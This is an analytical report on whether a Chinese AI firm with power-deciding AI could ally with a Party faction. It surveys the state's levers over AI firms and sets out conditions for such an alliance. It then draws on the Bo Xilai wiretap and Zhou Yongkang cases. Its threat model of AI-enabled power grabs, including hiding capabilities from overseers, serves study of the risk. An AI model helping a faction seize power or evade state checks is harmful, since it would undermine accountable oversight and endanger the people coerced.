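# Could a Chinese firm with decisive AI ally with a faction inside the Party-state?

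## Who holds power over a Chinese AI firm, and what a faction is

The Chinese Communist Party rules China and directs its government, courts, police and army. Together, the Party and these institutions are usually called the Party-state. About two dozen politicians sit on the Politburo, the Party's leading body. Seven of them form its Standing Committee, where Xi Jinping, Party leader since 2012, chairs the meetings and sets the agendas, according to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. Xi and the central bodies that act in his name make up the Party centre.

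China's leading AI developers are mostly private companies. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) notes that this is true even of the firms the science ministry has designated as national champions in AI. These companies still need the Party-state's permission to release their products, and their founders need permission to leave the country. Because officials can license, fund, investigate, detain and expropriate, many observers assume that no technology firm could become a rival power. This assumes that the officials who hold these powers will use them together, for one purpose.

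Suppose a firm had decisive AI, meaning AI strong enough that whoever controls it could settle a struggle for power. (No firm is known to have it.) If the Party-state acted as one, it would take the system or close the firm. But if it consists of officials with rival ambitions, one of them may prefer to protect the firm and use its system against the others. The firm would then need one sufficiently powerful ally inside the state, and would not have to defeat the state as a whole.

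In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) gives a version of the unitary picture, in which the Party mobilises state institutions, elite laboratories and firms together. Cheng and Lim find a looser arrangement, in which local governments influence firms more through subsidies than commands, and firms help shape the rules that govern them. Both accounts describe how the state steers companies in ordinary times. To understand a fight among the leaders, it also helps to know who holds which powers over a firm.

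### The means of pressure

| Means of pressure | Body that holds it | Who stands above that body |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of AI services | Cyberspace Administration of China | Cai Qi, through the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission |
| Review of foreign investment | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and Ministry of Commerce, jointly | Premier Li Qiang; for the NDRC also Ding Xuexiang and He Lifeng |
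| State shareholding | Central and local government investors | Many different owners |
| Computing power and telecoms | Centrally owned state companies; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | The State Council, China's cabinet |
| Travel bans | State Council (rules); immigration police (enforcement) | The State Council and the police hierarchy |
| Police detention | Ministry of Public Security and local police | The Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission |
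| Party discipline | Central Commission for Discipline Inspection | Li Xi, who heads it and sits on the Standing Committee |
| Army contracts | Central Military Commission and its procurement departments | Xi Jinping |

Some of these powers are limited. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, describes the Cyberspace Administration as the lead author and enforcer of China's binding AI rules, with a compulsory system for registering models and testing them before release. But the 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so a model kept for the firm's own use, or for a political ally's, would not need this registration and testing.

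The investment review applies to foreign money, so it does not cover a private understanding between a Chinese founder and a Chinese politician. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes the review's three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 business days, after which officials can forbid a transaction or order the parties to undo it.

Cheng and Lim find that government investors typically hold minority stakes and exert influence through board seats and preferred shares, while the founders often keep running the company. A local government that invests this way can press the firm, but its officials also have a reason to protect it, because the government would lose money and prestige if the firm failed.

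Computing power is probably the strongest economic lever in an emergency, because a model stops when its data centre loses electricity or its network connection. The state's control over computing power is growing. *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (Ren, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Zhang Yuzhuo, who chairs the commission that supervises centrally owned state companies, told those companies to act as key providers of AI computing infrastructure.

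The Party-state also has power over the people in a firm and their families. Rules in force since 15 September 2026 allow exit bans on citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security", according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Bloomberg reported two weeks later that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need Beijing's permission for even a short trip abroad, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

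The police can detain a founder. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (the discipline commission) investigates and detains Party members. It can also detain businesspeople it suspects of bribing officials, through the state supervisory body that shares its offices. Of the powers listed here, the commission's is the most dangerous to an alliance between a firm and a politician, because one investigation can cover both partners.

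An army contract can shelter a firm as well as pressure it, because military secrecy gives civilian regulators a reason not to intervene. Few officers can now offer that shelter. The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, records the removal of two senior generals from the Central Military Commission in January 2026. According to Wu's *Changes of Factional Dynamics under Xi Jinping*, only two of the Central Military Commission's seven members remain active, including Xi.

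### Who can make the levers work together

The best recent evidence that the Party-state holds leverage over AI firms as a single actor is the case of Manus. The company has Chinese founders and makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as coding an app or preparing a budget. Manus moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry said in January that it would review the deal (Quartz, 2026).

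The National Security Commission, a Party body that Xi leads, then called the sale a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base. This prompted several agencies to act at once under export-control, investment and competition law, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Beijing brands Meta's Manus acquisition as "conspiratorial"*. The NDRC summoned two of the founders in March, and the authorities then barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April the NDRC banned the purchase in a one-line statement, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. By August Manus had announced its return to independence, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

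So when a body chaired by Xi decides against a firm, separate agencies can act against it within months, and being based in Singapore does not protect it. The case is weaker evidence about firms with political allies in Beijing, because a sale to an American buyer gave no Chinese politician an obvious reason to defend the firm.

Xi has spent more than a decade building the means to coordinate in this way. *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations* (Hope, Johnson and colleagues) lists ten central commissions and groups that direct ministries and Party departments on particular subjects, many of which Xi created or upgraded in the reorganisations of 2013, 2018 and 2023. They have no legal powers of enforcement and no outside oversight. Xi heads half of them. Li Qiang heads the finance commission, and Ding Xuexiang heads the science and technology commission. Cai Qi heads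 two, including the cyberspace commission, which Xi used to chair. Cai also directs the Central Committee's General Office, and is the first person since the Mao era to hold that post while sitting on the Standing Committee.

Below that level, coordination on AI is rather vague. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries but never made the role public, and he cannot confirm how it works or how well. The right-hand column of the table shows that only Xi has clear authority over every row. Unitary leverage, to the extent it exists, therefore depends on what Xi learns, how soon, and whether his subordinates carry out his orders.

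The agencies do not act as one when left to themselves. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, the science ministry led AI policy from 2017 to early 2020, the Cyberspace Administration took the lead during the crackdown on technology companies, and the NDRC then rose to challenge it. The order in which agencies sign a major regulation affects their budgets and their officials' careers.

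In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft rule that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which no developer could do. Scholars objected publicly, and companies, especially Baidu, lobbied privately. The final version in July was milder, and the NDRC had become its second signatory. So firms already benefit from differences between agencies, at least on policy.

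*Policy Making in China* (1988), by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, gave the classic account of bargaining within the Chinese state, based on energy decisions. Ministries and provinces often hold equal rank, so neither can give the other a binding order. They bargain, and refer what they cannot settle to the next level up. This model became known as fragmented authoritarianism because authority is divided below the very top, although nobody outside the Party competes for it. It explains why a regulator might stall or defend a client industry. It does not explain why an official would risk prison for a company, which requires looking at factions, because a ministry's interest in growth is not a personal bond.

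### Factions and factional resources

A faction is a network of officials, tied by personal loyalty and the exchange of favours, who act together to gain or defend power. The patron at its centre is an official who gives protection or advancement in return for loyalty, money or services. Wu defines factions similarly and adds that the ties usually come from overlapping careers.

*From Power Balance to Dominant Faction in Xi Jinping's China* (Choi, Givens and MacDonald, 2021) explains why Chinese factions consist of a prominent leader's followers. The Party forbids factions, so nobody can build one with offices and a membership list, and groups rarely form around a single issue. The paper identifies four features of the bond between patron and client: they exchange benefits, have known each other for a long time, deal face to face, and hold unequal power.

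A company founder is not an official and so does not belong to a faction in the strict sense. But a founder can supply a factional resource, which is anything a faction can use against its rivals, such as money, information, appointments or armed force. An ordinary instrument of economic policy can also become a factional resource. Victor Shih's *Factions and Finance in China* (2008) argues that national leaders steered bank credit towards followers in the provinces in return for political support, and that this contributed to inflation. The loans also had a respectable public purpose, as would subsidised computing power for a promising AI firm.

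How useful a decisive AI system would be to a faction depends partly on how far factions go in their fights, and scholars disagree about that. Andrew Nathan proposed in 1973 that factions tend towards a balance because each cares most about its own survival, so when one grows too strong the others combine against it. In his phrase, they are "condemned to live together". Shih and colleagues later studied the Central Committee, the larger body from which the Politburo is drawn, between 1921 and 2007. They found that factions usually shared power, with exceptions when the Party faced a grave outside threat such as civil war.

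Tang Tsou, with the Cultural Revolution in mind, thought instead that a winning coalition can decisively defeat and eliminate its main rival, and that Party politicians act on that basis.

If Nathan is right, the other factions would unite against any faction that acquired decisive AI, provided they found out in time. But politicians who expect the loser to be destroyed, as they do in Tsou's view, have much stronger reasons to gamble on such a system early.

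Frederick Teiwes has doubted that factions explain much, because age, qualifications and time in post came to weigh more in promotions. Choi and colleagues reply that these criteria leave much of the choice open. Only 21 per cent of provincial Party secretaries between 1989 and 2018 rose higher, and ties to a top leader helped predict which ones did, even after allowing for age, qualifications, tenure and performance.

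The more pressing objection is that one faction has won. Choi and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that a faction is dominant when it holds about twice as many top posts as all its competitors combined, or more, and they conclude that Xi's faction has become dominant. They suggest that the balancing Nathan described failed partly because there were only two serious factions when Xi took over, those of his predecessors Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao. Jiang's faction was backing Xi, and Hu's had no third faction to ally with.

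Wu argues that factions now operate within Xi's own network. Everyone in the present Politburo broadly belongs to that network, but figures such as Li Qiang and Cai Qi have their own followings, which Wu calls sub-factions, and these compete. Xi encourages the competition because rivals who watch one another are easier to control. In the State Council, Li Qiang's ties to Xi date from Zhejiang province and He Lifeng's from Fujian, while Ding Xuexiang made his career in Shanghai, and each reports directly to Xi.

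Read alongside the table, this casts some doubt on unitary leverage. The politicians who oversee the NDRC belong to different branches of Xi's network, and Cai Qi, who heads yet another branch, oversees the licensing of AI models. Sheehan traces the NDRC's links to three senior leaders but admits he does not know what effect those links have in practice. Even so, no single group of friends holds all the levers.

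Wu's account also contains the best argument that an alliance would fail. Sub-factions advance by collecting evidence of corruption against each other's people and taking it to Xi, who no longer has much reason to protect the accused because they are usually someone else's clients. By April 2026 the Party had punished or begun investigating 47 members and alternates of the Central Committee elected in 2022, or 12.5 per cent, compared with 5.32 and 0.8 per cent at the same point in the two previous terms. A politician's private arrangement with a rich AI company would give rivals the kind of evidence they look for.

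Wu adds that competition among sub-factions is not aimed at the top leader, at least in the early stages of one-man rule. If a patron did want decisive AI, it would probably be to beat his peers, above all in the contest over who succeeds Xi. Nye (2026), in *Why Xi Jinping Is Purging China's Top Leaders*, expects the purges to end in a major succession crisis. Factions may be secondary only while the leader remains dominant.

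### Four conditions for a dangerous alliance

An alliance between an AI firm and a faction would endanger the Party centre only if four things were true at the same time:

1. The elite is split, so that some powerful official has a reason to take a very large risk.
2. That official, as patron, can shield the firm from the levers that other people hold.
3. The firm's AI has a capability that converts into power over people or institutions.
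4. The allies have enough time to use it before anyone who could stop them finds out.

Splits among the supreme leader's subordinates are common in the Party's history, but a split that reaches the leader is much rarer and harder for a firm to count on. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Terminal Authority*, power struggles are frequent and brutal, yet no supreme leader since 1949 has fallen for good. Choi and colleagues count three heads of the Party who lost their posts after Mao: Hua Guofeng, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang. These cases are compatible with *Terminal Authority*, because all three held the highest title while Deng Xiaoping, who did not, had more real power or was gaining it.

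Protecting a firm takes more power than doing it favours. A patron with influence over the Cyberspace Administration could ease a registration or suppress a test result, but that influence would not extend to the police, the discipline commission or the electricity supply. High rank does not guarantee a patron's own safety either. Zhou Yongkang, who had overseen the whole police system from the Standing Committee, went to prison for life. The most useful protector might be someone who has no direct authority over any of these bodies but controls which reports reach Xi, because so much of the coordination between agencies goes through him.

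Whether an AI capability gives a patron power depends on what the patron lacks. Money buys loyalty, and information can destroy a rival. Bo Xilai, Party chief of the city of Chongqing until 2012, had access to wiretaps. A model that leads the rankings in mathematics does neither by itself. To give a patron power, it would have to find compromising material, predict or steer other officials' behavior, break into their systems, or take over work that now requires the consent of many soldiers and clerks. Writers on AI-enabled coups worry most about the last of these, because needing many people's cooperation has always limited what small groups can do.

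The present controls on Chinese AI firms most affect how long a firm could hide a new capability from the state. The Carnegie Endowment writes that some staff of DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI start-up, have reportedly handed in their passports, and that the authorities of its home province, Zhejiang, reportedly screen its investors. Officials who watch a firm that closely may notice a new capability early. They may also be the first to see its uses, and provincial officials have patrons they could tell.

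Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. A patron who brings in more officials for protection also adds people who could inform on him. A deeper split gives politicians more reason to seek an unusual weapon, but it also gives their rivals more reason to check whether they have one. The conditions are therefore less likely to occur together than they would seem if considered separately. How much less likely depends on how fast the AI could act, since a patron who needs cover for a week is in a very different position from one who needs it for three years.

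### How far to trust the record

Most of what is known about such alliances comes from the side that won. After a purge, the discipline commission and the courts publish a verdict, and the loser seldom gets to answer it. The victors have reason to present a rival as corrupt, to make a loose acquaintance look like a conspiracy, and to leave out whatever would embarrass people still in office. A charge based on property deeds or bank transfers is more credible than a charge of disloyalty, but even accurate evidence of bribery does not explain why the Party pursued one official and spared another who behaved similarly.

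Official documents can give exact figures and still reveal very little to outsiders. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) lists 162 full members and 117 alternates in attendance at the October 2026 meeting. The committee began its term in 2022 with 376 people, so 97, about a quarter, were absent. Some will have died or fallen ill, but the communique doesn't explain the absences. There were about twice as many absentees as the punished or investigated members Wu had counted six months earlier.

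Reporters rely on anonymous sources for information missing from the official record. Reports of the National Security Commission's role in the Manus case, the exit bans on Manus's founders and the travel rules for executives' families all came from such sources. These people may be well placed and truthful, but they may also belong to a faction and leak to a foreign newspaper to help their side in the struggle they describe.

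Scholars who avoid gossip have to infer factional ties from officials' careers, but a shared posting in 1995 is weak evidence of whom an official would protect in 2026. Choi and colleagues mostly count officials as clients of a leader if they once worked in the same unit at the same time, and concede that they cannot observe the exchange of favours that makes a tie factional. Their data list Xi, when he was a provincial leader, among the clients of Jiang Zemin.

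Judgements made during a struggle have been even worse. On 30 June 2025 the Politburo discussed new regulations for the central commissions. The commissions were to coordinate but "avoid taking over others' functions or overstepping boundaries", according to the official text reproduced in China Daily's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025). Hope and colleagues showed that one could read the regulations as Xi increasing his control or as other leaders limiting it, and remarked that outside analysts have a poor record of telling the difference at the time. Sixteen months later Xi still presented the Politburo's report to the Central Committee, which fits the first reading better.

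Alliances that were never exposed are the hardest gap in the evidence to correct for. Almost every known partnership between a Chinese politician and a businessperson is known because it ended in an arrest, a flight abroad or a trial. Partnerships whose patron won or retired in peace left no case file, so the known cases overstate how often these alliances fail. They may also overstate how closely the partners worked together, since prosecutors describe them that way. The known cases are good evidence of what officials and businesspeople have been willing to do for each other, and of how the Party centre caught those it caught. However, they cannot be used to calculate a success rate, and the absence of any publicly known alliance around an AI firm today is only weak evidence that none exists.

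## Bo Xilai, Xu Ming and the Chongqing wiretaps, 2007–2013

Bo Xilai's fall is unusually well documented for a Chinese purge, because it involved a murder, a foreign consulate and a trial that the court reported online as it happened. Bo had a billionaire friend, Xu Ming, who paid his family's bills, and a police surveillance system that, by some accounts, was used to listen in on the Party leader himself. A court examined the money in public, but almost everything known about the tapping of national leaders comes from anonymous sources.

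### From Dalian to the courtroom

Bo was a princeling, the son of a senior Party leader, former vice premier Bo Yibo. He became mayor of the port city of Dalian in 1992, then governor of the surrounding province, Liaoning, and minister of commerce in 2004. In late 2007 he joined the Politburo and took over as Party chief of Chongqing, a vast municipality in the southwest. He had reportedly hoped to become a vice premier instead, and he treated Chongqing as a way back to Beijing.

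Bo wanted a seat on the Standing Committee, which then had nine members, most of them due to retire in autumn 2012. Contenders usually court the senior leaders discreetly, but Bo campaigned more or less openly, with Mao-era songs, public housing and a drive against organised crime led by his police chief, Wang Lijun. The police arrested an estimated 5,700 people between 2009 and 2011, including businesspeople and officials as well as gangsters.

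The death of Neil Heywood, a British businessman who had quarrelled with Bo's wife, Gu Kailai, about money, ruined Bo's plans. According to Xinhua's account of Wang's trial, Gu and a household aide poisoned Heywood in a Chongqing hotel on the night of 13 November 2011. The next day she told Wang how she had done it, and he secretly recorded her. He then gave the case to a deputy who was close to Gu, kept quiet about the recording, and gave Gu the hard disk from the hotel's cameras. The police concluded that Heywood had died suddenly after drinking. Zhang Jianjing notes in *Gu Kailai* that courts later jailed four senior Chongqing officers for five to eleven years over the cover-up.

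Wang and Gu fell out within weeks. On 28 January 2012 Wang told Bo that Gu was a suspect, and Bo slapped him the next morning. Bo removed him as police chief on 2 February. Four days later Wang went to the US consulate in nearby Chengdu and applied for political asylum. He stayed for about 33 hours and left in the custody of state security officers from the central government.

Bo tried to contain the damage. According to China Daily's *Bo Xilai gets life in prison* (2013), the judges found that he let Gu sit in on official meetings about the crisis and backed her idea of having a hospital fake a diagnosis of mental illness for Wang. The Party leadership dismissed him from Chongqing on 15 March and suspended him from the Politburo in April. In August a court gave Gu a suspended death sentence for murder. Wang was sentenced to 15 years in September. Wong (2012), in *Police Chief in Chinese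 Murder Scandal Convicted and Sentenced to 15 Years*, called the sentence relatively lenient and noted that Wang had helped investigators with other people's cases.

Bo stood trial in Jinan in August 2013 and denied all the charges. On 22 September the court sentenced him to life for taking bribes, 15 years for embezzlement and seven years for abuse of power, Deutsche Welle (2013) reported. The abuse of power charge concerned his obstruction of the Heywood case, and the verdict did not mention wiretapping. A higher court rejected his appeal a month after the verdict.

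### What Xu Ming paid for

Xu founded his company, Dalian Shide, in 1992, the year Bo became mayor, and it grew through city contracts. It later made building materials and home appliances, dealt in insurance and property, and owned the city's football club. Forbes ranked Xu as China's eighth-richest person in 2005, according to Reuters' *Business ally of China's Bo Xilai dies in prison*.

The court found that Gu and the couple's son, Bo Guagua, had accepted money and property worth 19.33 million yuan from Xu, and that Bo knew about it and did not object. Xu testified that he had paid for a villa on the French Riviera and for the son's travel and credit card bills. Another businessman, Tang Xiaolin, had given Bo 1.1 million yuan in cash. The bribes, taken between 1999 and 2012, came to 20.44 million yuan, or about $3.3 million. The judges left out 1.34 million yuan in air tickets because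 the prosecutors had not shown that Xu paid for them with Bo's knowledge. The embezzlement charge, which did not involve Xu, concerned 5 million yuan that an unnamed higher authority had paid for a building project in Dalian and that ended up in an account Gu had chosen.

The favours the court listed in return look rather small. Bo helped Dalian Shide bring in a football-shaped sightseeing balloon and supported its bid for a petrochemical project. Reporters heard of larger favours. According to a New York Times article reproduced in MCLC List's *Bo's fall put allies in peril*, Xu started property developments in Chongqing through a web of companies soon after the crackdown began, and one person said Bo always gave him an advantage in business.

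Xu also bought help from the police, according to prosecutors' claims relayed by Xinhua. They said that in April 2009 he provided 2.85 million yuan for two flats in Beijing, which Wang Lijun registered in his father-in-law's name. That July, at Xu's request, Wang ordered officers to release three detainees. Prosecutors also said that a second Dalian businessman, Yu Junshi, paid the rent on a villa for Wang and obtained the release of another detainee. The court convicted Wang of bribery, though his lawyer disputed that charge while accepting most of the official account of the trial. If the claims are accurate, Xu could get detainees released in Chongqing when the city's entrepreneurs were terrified of being detained. The founder of a motorcycle company arranged a banquet with Yu because of that fear, according to the founder's friends, one of whom said that "all the bosses needed protection".

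Nothing in the court's findings suggests that Xu's money bought anyone's support for Bo's promotion. The money went on a house, travel and Bo's son's expenses, and came to less than half a per cent of the $690 million that Forbes estimated Xu was worth around the time of his arrest. Judging by the verdict alone, Xu was a longtime friend who looked after Bo's family and did well out of it. That may understate what he did for Bo politically, because the prosecutors only needed to prove bribery and the Party had no wish to publish a list of other officials who had taken Xu's money.

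Such a list might have been awkward, because Bo was not Xu's only powerful friend. Huang (2013), in *Don't expect less corruption in China after Bo Xilai trial*, writes that people knew Xu as the "secret wallet" of several senior leaders. Public records and former business partners linked him to relatives of Wen Jiabao, then premier and one of Bo's main rivals, according to New York Times reporting carried by the Taipei Times (2013). Xu had also travelled to the Middle East with a state councillor in 2002, and two Politburo members had visited his company. The same reporting found no evidence that he paid any of these people as he paid the Bo family. He seems to have kept on good terms with more than one camp, which would be sensible for a businessman who could not tell which would win.

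None of these connections visibly helped Xu. His company lost contact with him on 14 March 2012, the day before Bo's dismissal, according to MCLC List's *billionaire under investigation in Bo Xilai case*. Officials in Dalian and Liaoning, at the discipline commission and at the public security ministry all told reporters they had no information about him. He reappeared 17 months later as a witness against Bo. He testified that he had not told Bo about most of the payments, which helped Bo's defence, but the judges concluded that Bo had known about them.

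The authorities never announced Xu's trial. Prism, an investigative site run by the internet company Tencent, later reported that he had been sentenced to four years for offering the Bo family 20.6 million yuan in bribes, according to the South China Morning Post. That roughly equals the sum accepted at Bo's trial plus the disputed air tickets, so Xu may have gone to prison partly for bribes that Bo's judges thought unproven. He died in a prison in the city of Wuhan on 4 December 2015, aged 44. Zhang (2015), in *Former tycoon dies at 44 in prison*, gave the cause as disease and his expected release date as September 2016. Prism reported a heart attack. Mai pointed out that Xu had told friends he was in excellent health, and that the authorities cremated him within days. Reuters relayed a former company executive's statement that he had heart problems, and nobody has produced evidence of foul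 play.

Xu's case is relevant to any AI founder who relies on a patron. Xu was the easiest member of the alliance to seize, and he disappeared before Bo had formally lost his job. Xu's evidence then helped send Bo to prison for life.

### The listening system

The fullest account of the surveillance is *Ousted Chinese Leader Is Said to Have Spied on Other Top Officials* (2012), for which Ansfield and Johnson of the New York Times spoke to nearly a dozen people with Party ties. These sources said the eavesdropping began several years before Bo's fall as part of a state-funded surveillance programme. Wang Lijun designed the programme, whose declared purposes were fighting crime and keeping order. An official at a central government media outlet called it a "comprehensive package bugging system" that covered everything from telephones to the internet.

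Wang and Bo brought in several cybersecurity experts from outside the police, including Fang Binxing, president of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Fang is often called the father of the Great Firewall, China's system of internet censorship. State media reported that he advised Chongqing on a new police information centre that used cloud computing. Late in 2011 his university made Wang a visiting professor. Ansfield and Johnson do not report that Fang knew of any tap on a national leader, and he may have thought he was advising on ordinary police work. A technology company could similarly sell a city's police force a system for catching criminals and never learn who else the police chief was watching.

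The police certainly used the system against criminal suspects and the people around them. Li Jun, a property developer who later fled abroad, said he and other businesspeople passed notes, took the batteries out of their phones and collected unregistered SIM cards. Li Zhuang, a Beijing lawyer, phoned a client's wife and arranged to visit her later that day in a hospital on the outskirts of Beijing. Chongqing officers were waiting for him there, about 900 miles from their own city.

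An unnamed political analyst, citing a colonel, told the reporters that Bo wanted to know what senior leaders really thought of him and had tried to tap nearly all of those who visited Chongqing, including Zhou Yongkang, who reportedly supported him. Two unnamed journalists said that operatives had also been caught listening to a conversation between the office of Hu Jintao, then Party leader and president, and Liu Guanglei, Wang's predecessor as Chongqing's police chief.

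The most serious incident took place in August 2011, when Ma Wen, the minister of supervision and a senior anti-corruption official, called Hu over a high-security landline from the state guesthouse in Chongqing. Special devices, which the sources did not explain, detected that someone was listening, and an investigation traced the tap to local officials. The sources said Bo had ordered the monitoring of Ma's line. According to a Reuters report that The National cites, Bo claimed that Hu was intercepted by mistake. That is possible, since a tap meant for a visiting inspector would have picked up anyone she called.

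Beijing then sent investigators after Wang rather than Bo. By the start of 2012 the discipline commission had as many as four teams in Chongqing, two of them undercover, according to the analyst. The National adds that the bugging made their work harder because Chongqing could listen to them too. Bo tried to blame Wang. Before he fled, Wang sent the commission two complaints accusing Bo of ordering taps on central leaders, the first anonymous and the second under his own name. The commission rejected both. Wang had also bugged Bo and Gu, and Bo found out.

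### How much of the wiretapping is proven

Official sources confirm part of this story. Prosecutors charged that from 2010 Wang repeatedly used "technical reconnaissance measures" against many people, either without approval or with forged approval papers, and the court convicted him. Technical reconnaissance is the Chinese legal term for covert surveillance such as phone tapping. According to the Beijing Review (2012), the court heard this charge in closed session because it involved state secrets. Xinhua's account of the trial does not name anyone Wang spied on. Radio Free Asia's *Top Cop 'Covered Up' Murder* noted that the charge fitted the rumours about central leaders, but called those rumours unconfirmed.

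A court found that Wang carried out illegal surveillance, but it did not find that Hu was wiretapped. The closed hearing doesn't settle whether Hu was a target, because the police would want to protect their methods whoever the targets were.

The insiders told Ansfield and Johnson in April 2012 that the Party regarded the wiretapping as one of Bo's worst offences but was keeping quiet because admitting to it would be too damaging. They expected the charges against him to cover only money and the killing, as they did sixteen months later. This makes the insiders somewhat more credible, since they evidently knew how the leadership planned to handle the case. But the charges would have been the same if the tap on Hu had never happened and people hostile to Bo had made it up.

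A detail about one police officer fits the insiders' version better. They described Wang Pengfei as Wang Lijun's wiretapping specialist and said that Bo had him detained after Wang Lijun's arrest. According to the verdict against Bo, he did ask the police to interrogate Wang Pengfei, who appears there only as an officer who knew about the Heywood cover-up. Xinhua reported that Wang Pengfei had earlier headed the Chongqing police's technical reconnaissance corps, so the insiders were right about who he was several months before Xinhua's account appeared. But Bo may have wanted him questioned only about Heywood.

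Chongqing's police probably listened in on some visiting officials, and it is fairly likely that they picked up the call to Hu. It is much less certain that Bo meant to spy on the Party leader. The sources spoke after Bo's fall, when it was safe and perhaps useful to make him look like a traitor.

### The affair and the four conditions

Bo's case fairly easily meets the first condition for a dangerous alliance, a split in the elite. Many top posts were about to fall vacant, and he had rivals for them. His quarrel was with politicians of roughly his own rank, and Hu was about to retire. But wiretapping Hu, or appearing to, also set Bo against the Party centre. One of the insiders said that everyone in China was improving their surveillance, but "not everyone dares to monitor party central leaders". Only one member of the Standing Committee reportedly opposed Bo's dismissal, which looks like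 the balancing Andrew Nathan expected of factions.

Bo could protect his allies far better inside Chongqing than outside it. He could have police officers interrogated, block a promotion and remove his police chief, Wang, without following the Party's procedures. By some accounts, dozens of carloads of Chongqing police followed Wang to Chengdu and surrounded the consulate, until Beijing ordered them home. But Bo had no authority over the discipline commission, the state security officers who collected Wang, or the technicians who checked the leader's telephone lines. A firm with a provincial patron would also be exposed to central agencies that its patron didn't control.

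The surveillance system also gave Bo less power over other leaders than it might seem. According to Ansfield and Johnson, most of the leaders' phones are so insecure that officials convey important information in person or on paper, and Ma's conversation with Hu was probably not about anything vital. Bo could learn who praised him insincerely. He could perhaps also collect damaging material on his rivals, as one internal indictment from March 2012 accused him of doing, but he is not known to have used any of it to coerce another leader. An AI model analysing the same calls would have the same problem, because it could not recover what the leaders had never said on the phone.

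The system ran for years without any known objection from Beijing, presumably because other cities were buying similar equipment for the same stated purpose. After the centre detected the tap on Hu, it took about seven months to dismiss Bo. During that time it investigated his subordinate and rejected two complaints that named Bo. It may have hesitated because he had powerful supporters, or because it could not use the wiretapping against him in public. If Bo had had a weapon that could decide the succession, seven months might have been enough time to use it.

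The detection equipment mattered mainly because it led investigators to pursue Wang, whom Bo declined to protect. Wang knew about the murder and had Gu's confession on tape, so he could give Beijing evidence of a crime it could prosecute openly. If Bo had stood by his police chief, or if Gu had not killed anyone, the wiretapping alone might have kept Bo from being promoted without sending him to prison.

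The state paid for the surveillance system, and there is no evidence that Xu had anything to do with it. A firm that supplied a patron with powerful AI would combine Xu's role with Wang's, but in one respect it would be closer to Wang. Bo's family could spend Xu's money without him. But because Wang ran the listening equipment, Bo had to rely on him for what it picked up and could not stop him from turning it on Bo's own household.

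## Zhou Yongkang and his network in oil and the police, 2012–2015

Zhou Yongkang supervised the police, prosecutors and courts of the whole country, while Bo Xilai, whom he reportedly supported, commanded the police of one city. Zhou retired from the Standing Committee in November 2012. By the end of 2013, according to press reports, guards were holding him and his wife, and in June 2015 a court sentenced him to life in prison. He was the first former member of the Standing Committee to face corruption charges. His case is a strong test of whether running the agencies that arrest people can protect a politician and his business friends, and it did not protect Zhou or his.

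### What Zhou controlled

Zhou started as a technician in the Liaohe oil field in the northeast, and by 1996 he ran the China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), a huge state oil company. He became Party chief of Sichuan province in 1999, joined the Politburo in 2002 and took over the Ministry of Public Security the following year. In 2007 he rose to the Standing Committee and became head of the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, according to Wedeman's *Corruption, Faction, and Succession*.

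*Continuous Purges* (Guoguang Wu, 2020) describes that commission as supervising the whole coercive apparatus apart from the army. Its head has authority over the police, prosecutors and judges. Similar commissions exist in the provinces and cities, and in Zhou's time their heads often ran the local police as well. But Zhou did not command the army, and the discipline commission was a separate body.

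Zhou's police posts gave his family and friends protection. Guoguang Wu writes that Huang Ming, the police chief of Zhou's home province of Jiangsu, took care of Zhou's extended family there and became a vice minister of public security under him. One of Zhou's younger brothers reportedly used the family name to intervene in lawsuits and get people released.

Most of the money came from oil and went through Zhou's elder son, Zhou Bin. In 2004 Zhou Bin set up a technology company that soon won a contract to computerise more than 8,000 filling stations belonging to PetroChina, CNPC's main subsidiary. A few years later two companies he controlled reportedly bought the rights to two blocks of a state oil field for between 10 and 20 million yuan, and sold the rights to one block for 550 million. The buyer then discovered that he could drill on only 13 square kilometres of that block, and Zhou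 Bin's side gave him the second block as compensation.

Deals like these required an ally inside CNPC, the state oil company. Zhou's protégé Jiang Jiemin became its chairman and then head of the commission that supervises centrally owned state companies.

Zhou left behind officials in Sichuan whose careers he had helped. Li Chuncheng rose through the provincial Party while Zhou was its chief and later became its deputy secretary. Two of Zhou's former personal secretaries, Guo Yongxiang and Li Chongxi, also reached high provincial office. Businesspeople close to the family did well in the province too. Wu Bing, who managed companies for Zhou Bin, developed a hydropower station costing 5.3 billion yuan. A company part-owned by Zhou's nephew, Zhou Feng, obtained the right to mine potash over a vast area, according to the South China Morning Post's *Complex web unravels as trial of China's disgraced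 security tsar follows the money*.

Liu Han, another Sichuan businessman, ran the conglomerate Hanlong, which Wedeman describes as a front for a criminal syndicate. Hanlong reportedly paid 20 million yuan for the rights to a mountain resort, although a valuation put them at only 5 or 6 million. The seller was a company that Zhou Bin's wife had helped found. Liu and Zhou Bin later set up a power company that applied for a bank loan of 600 million yuan.

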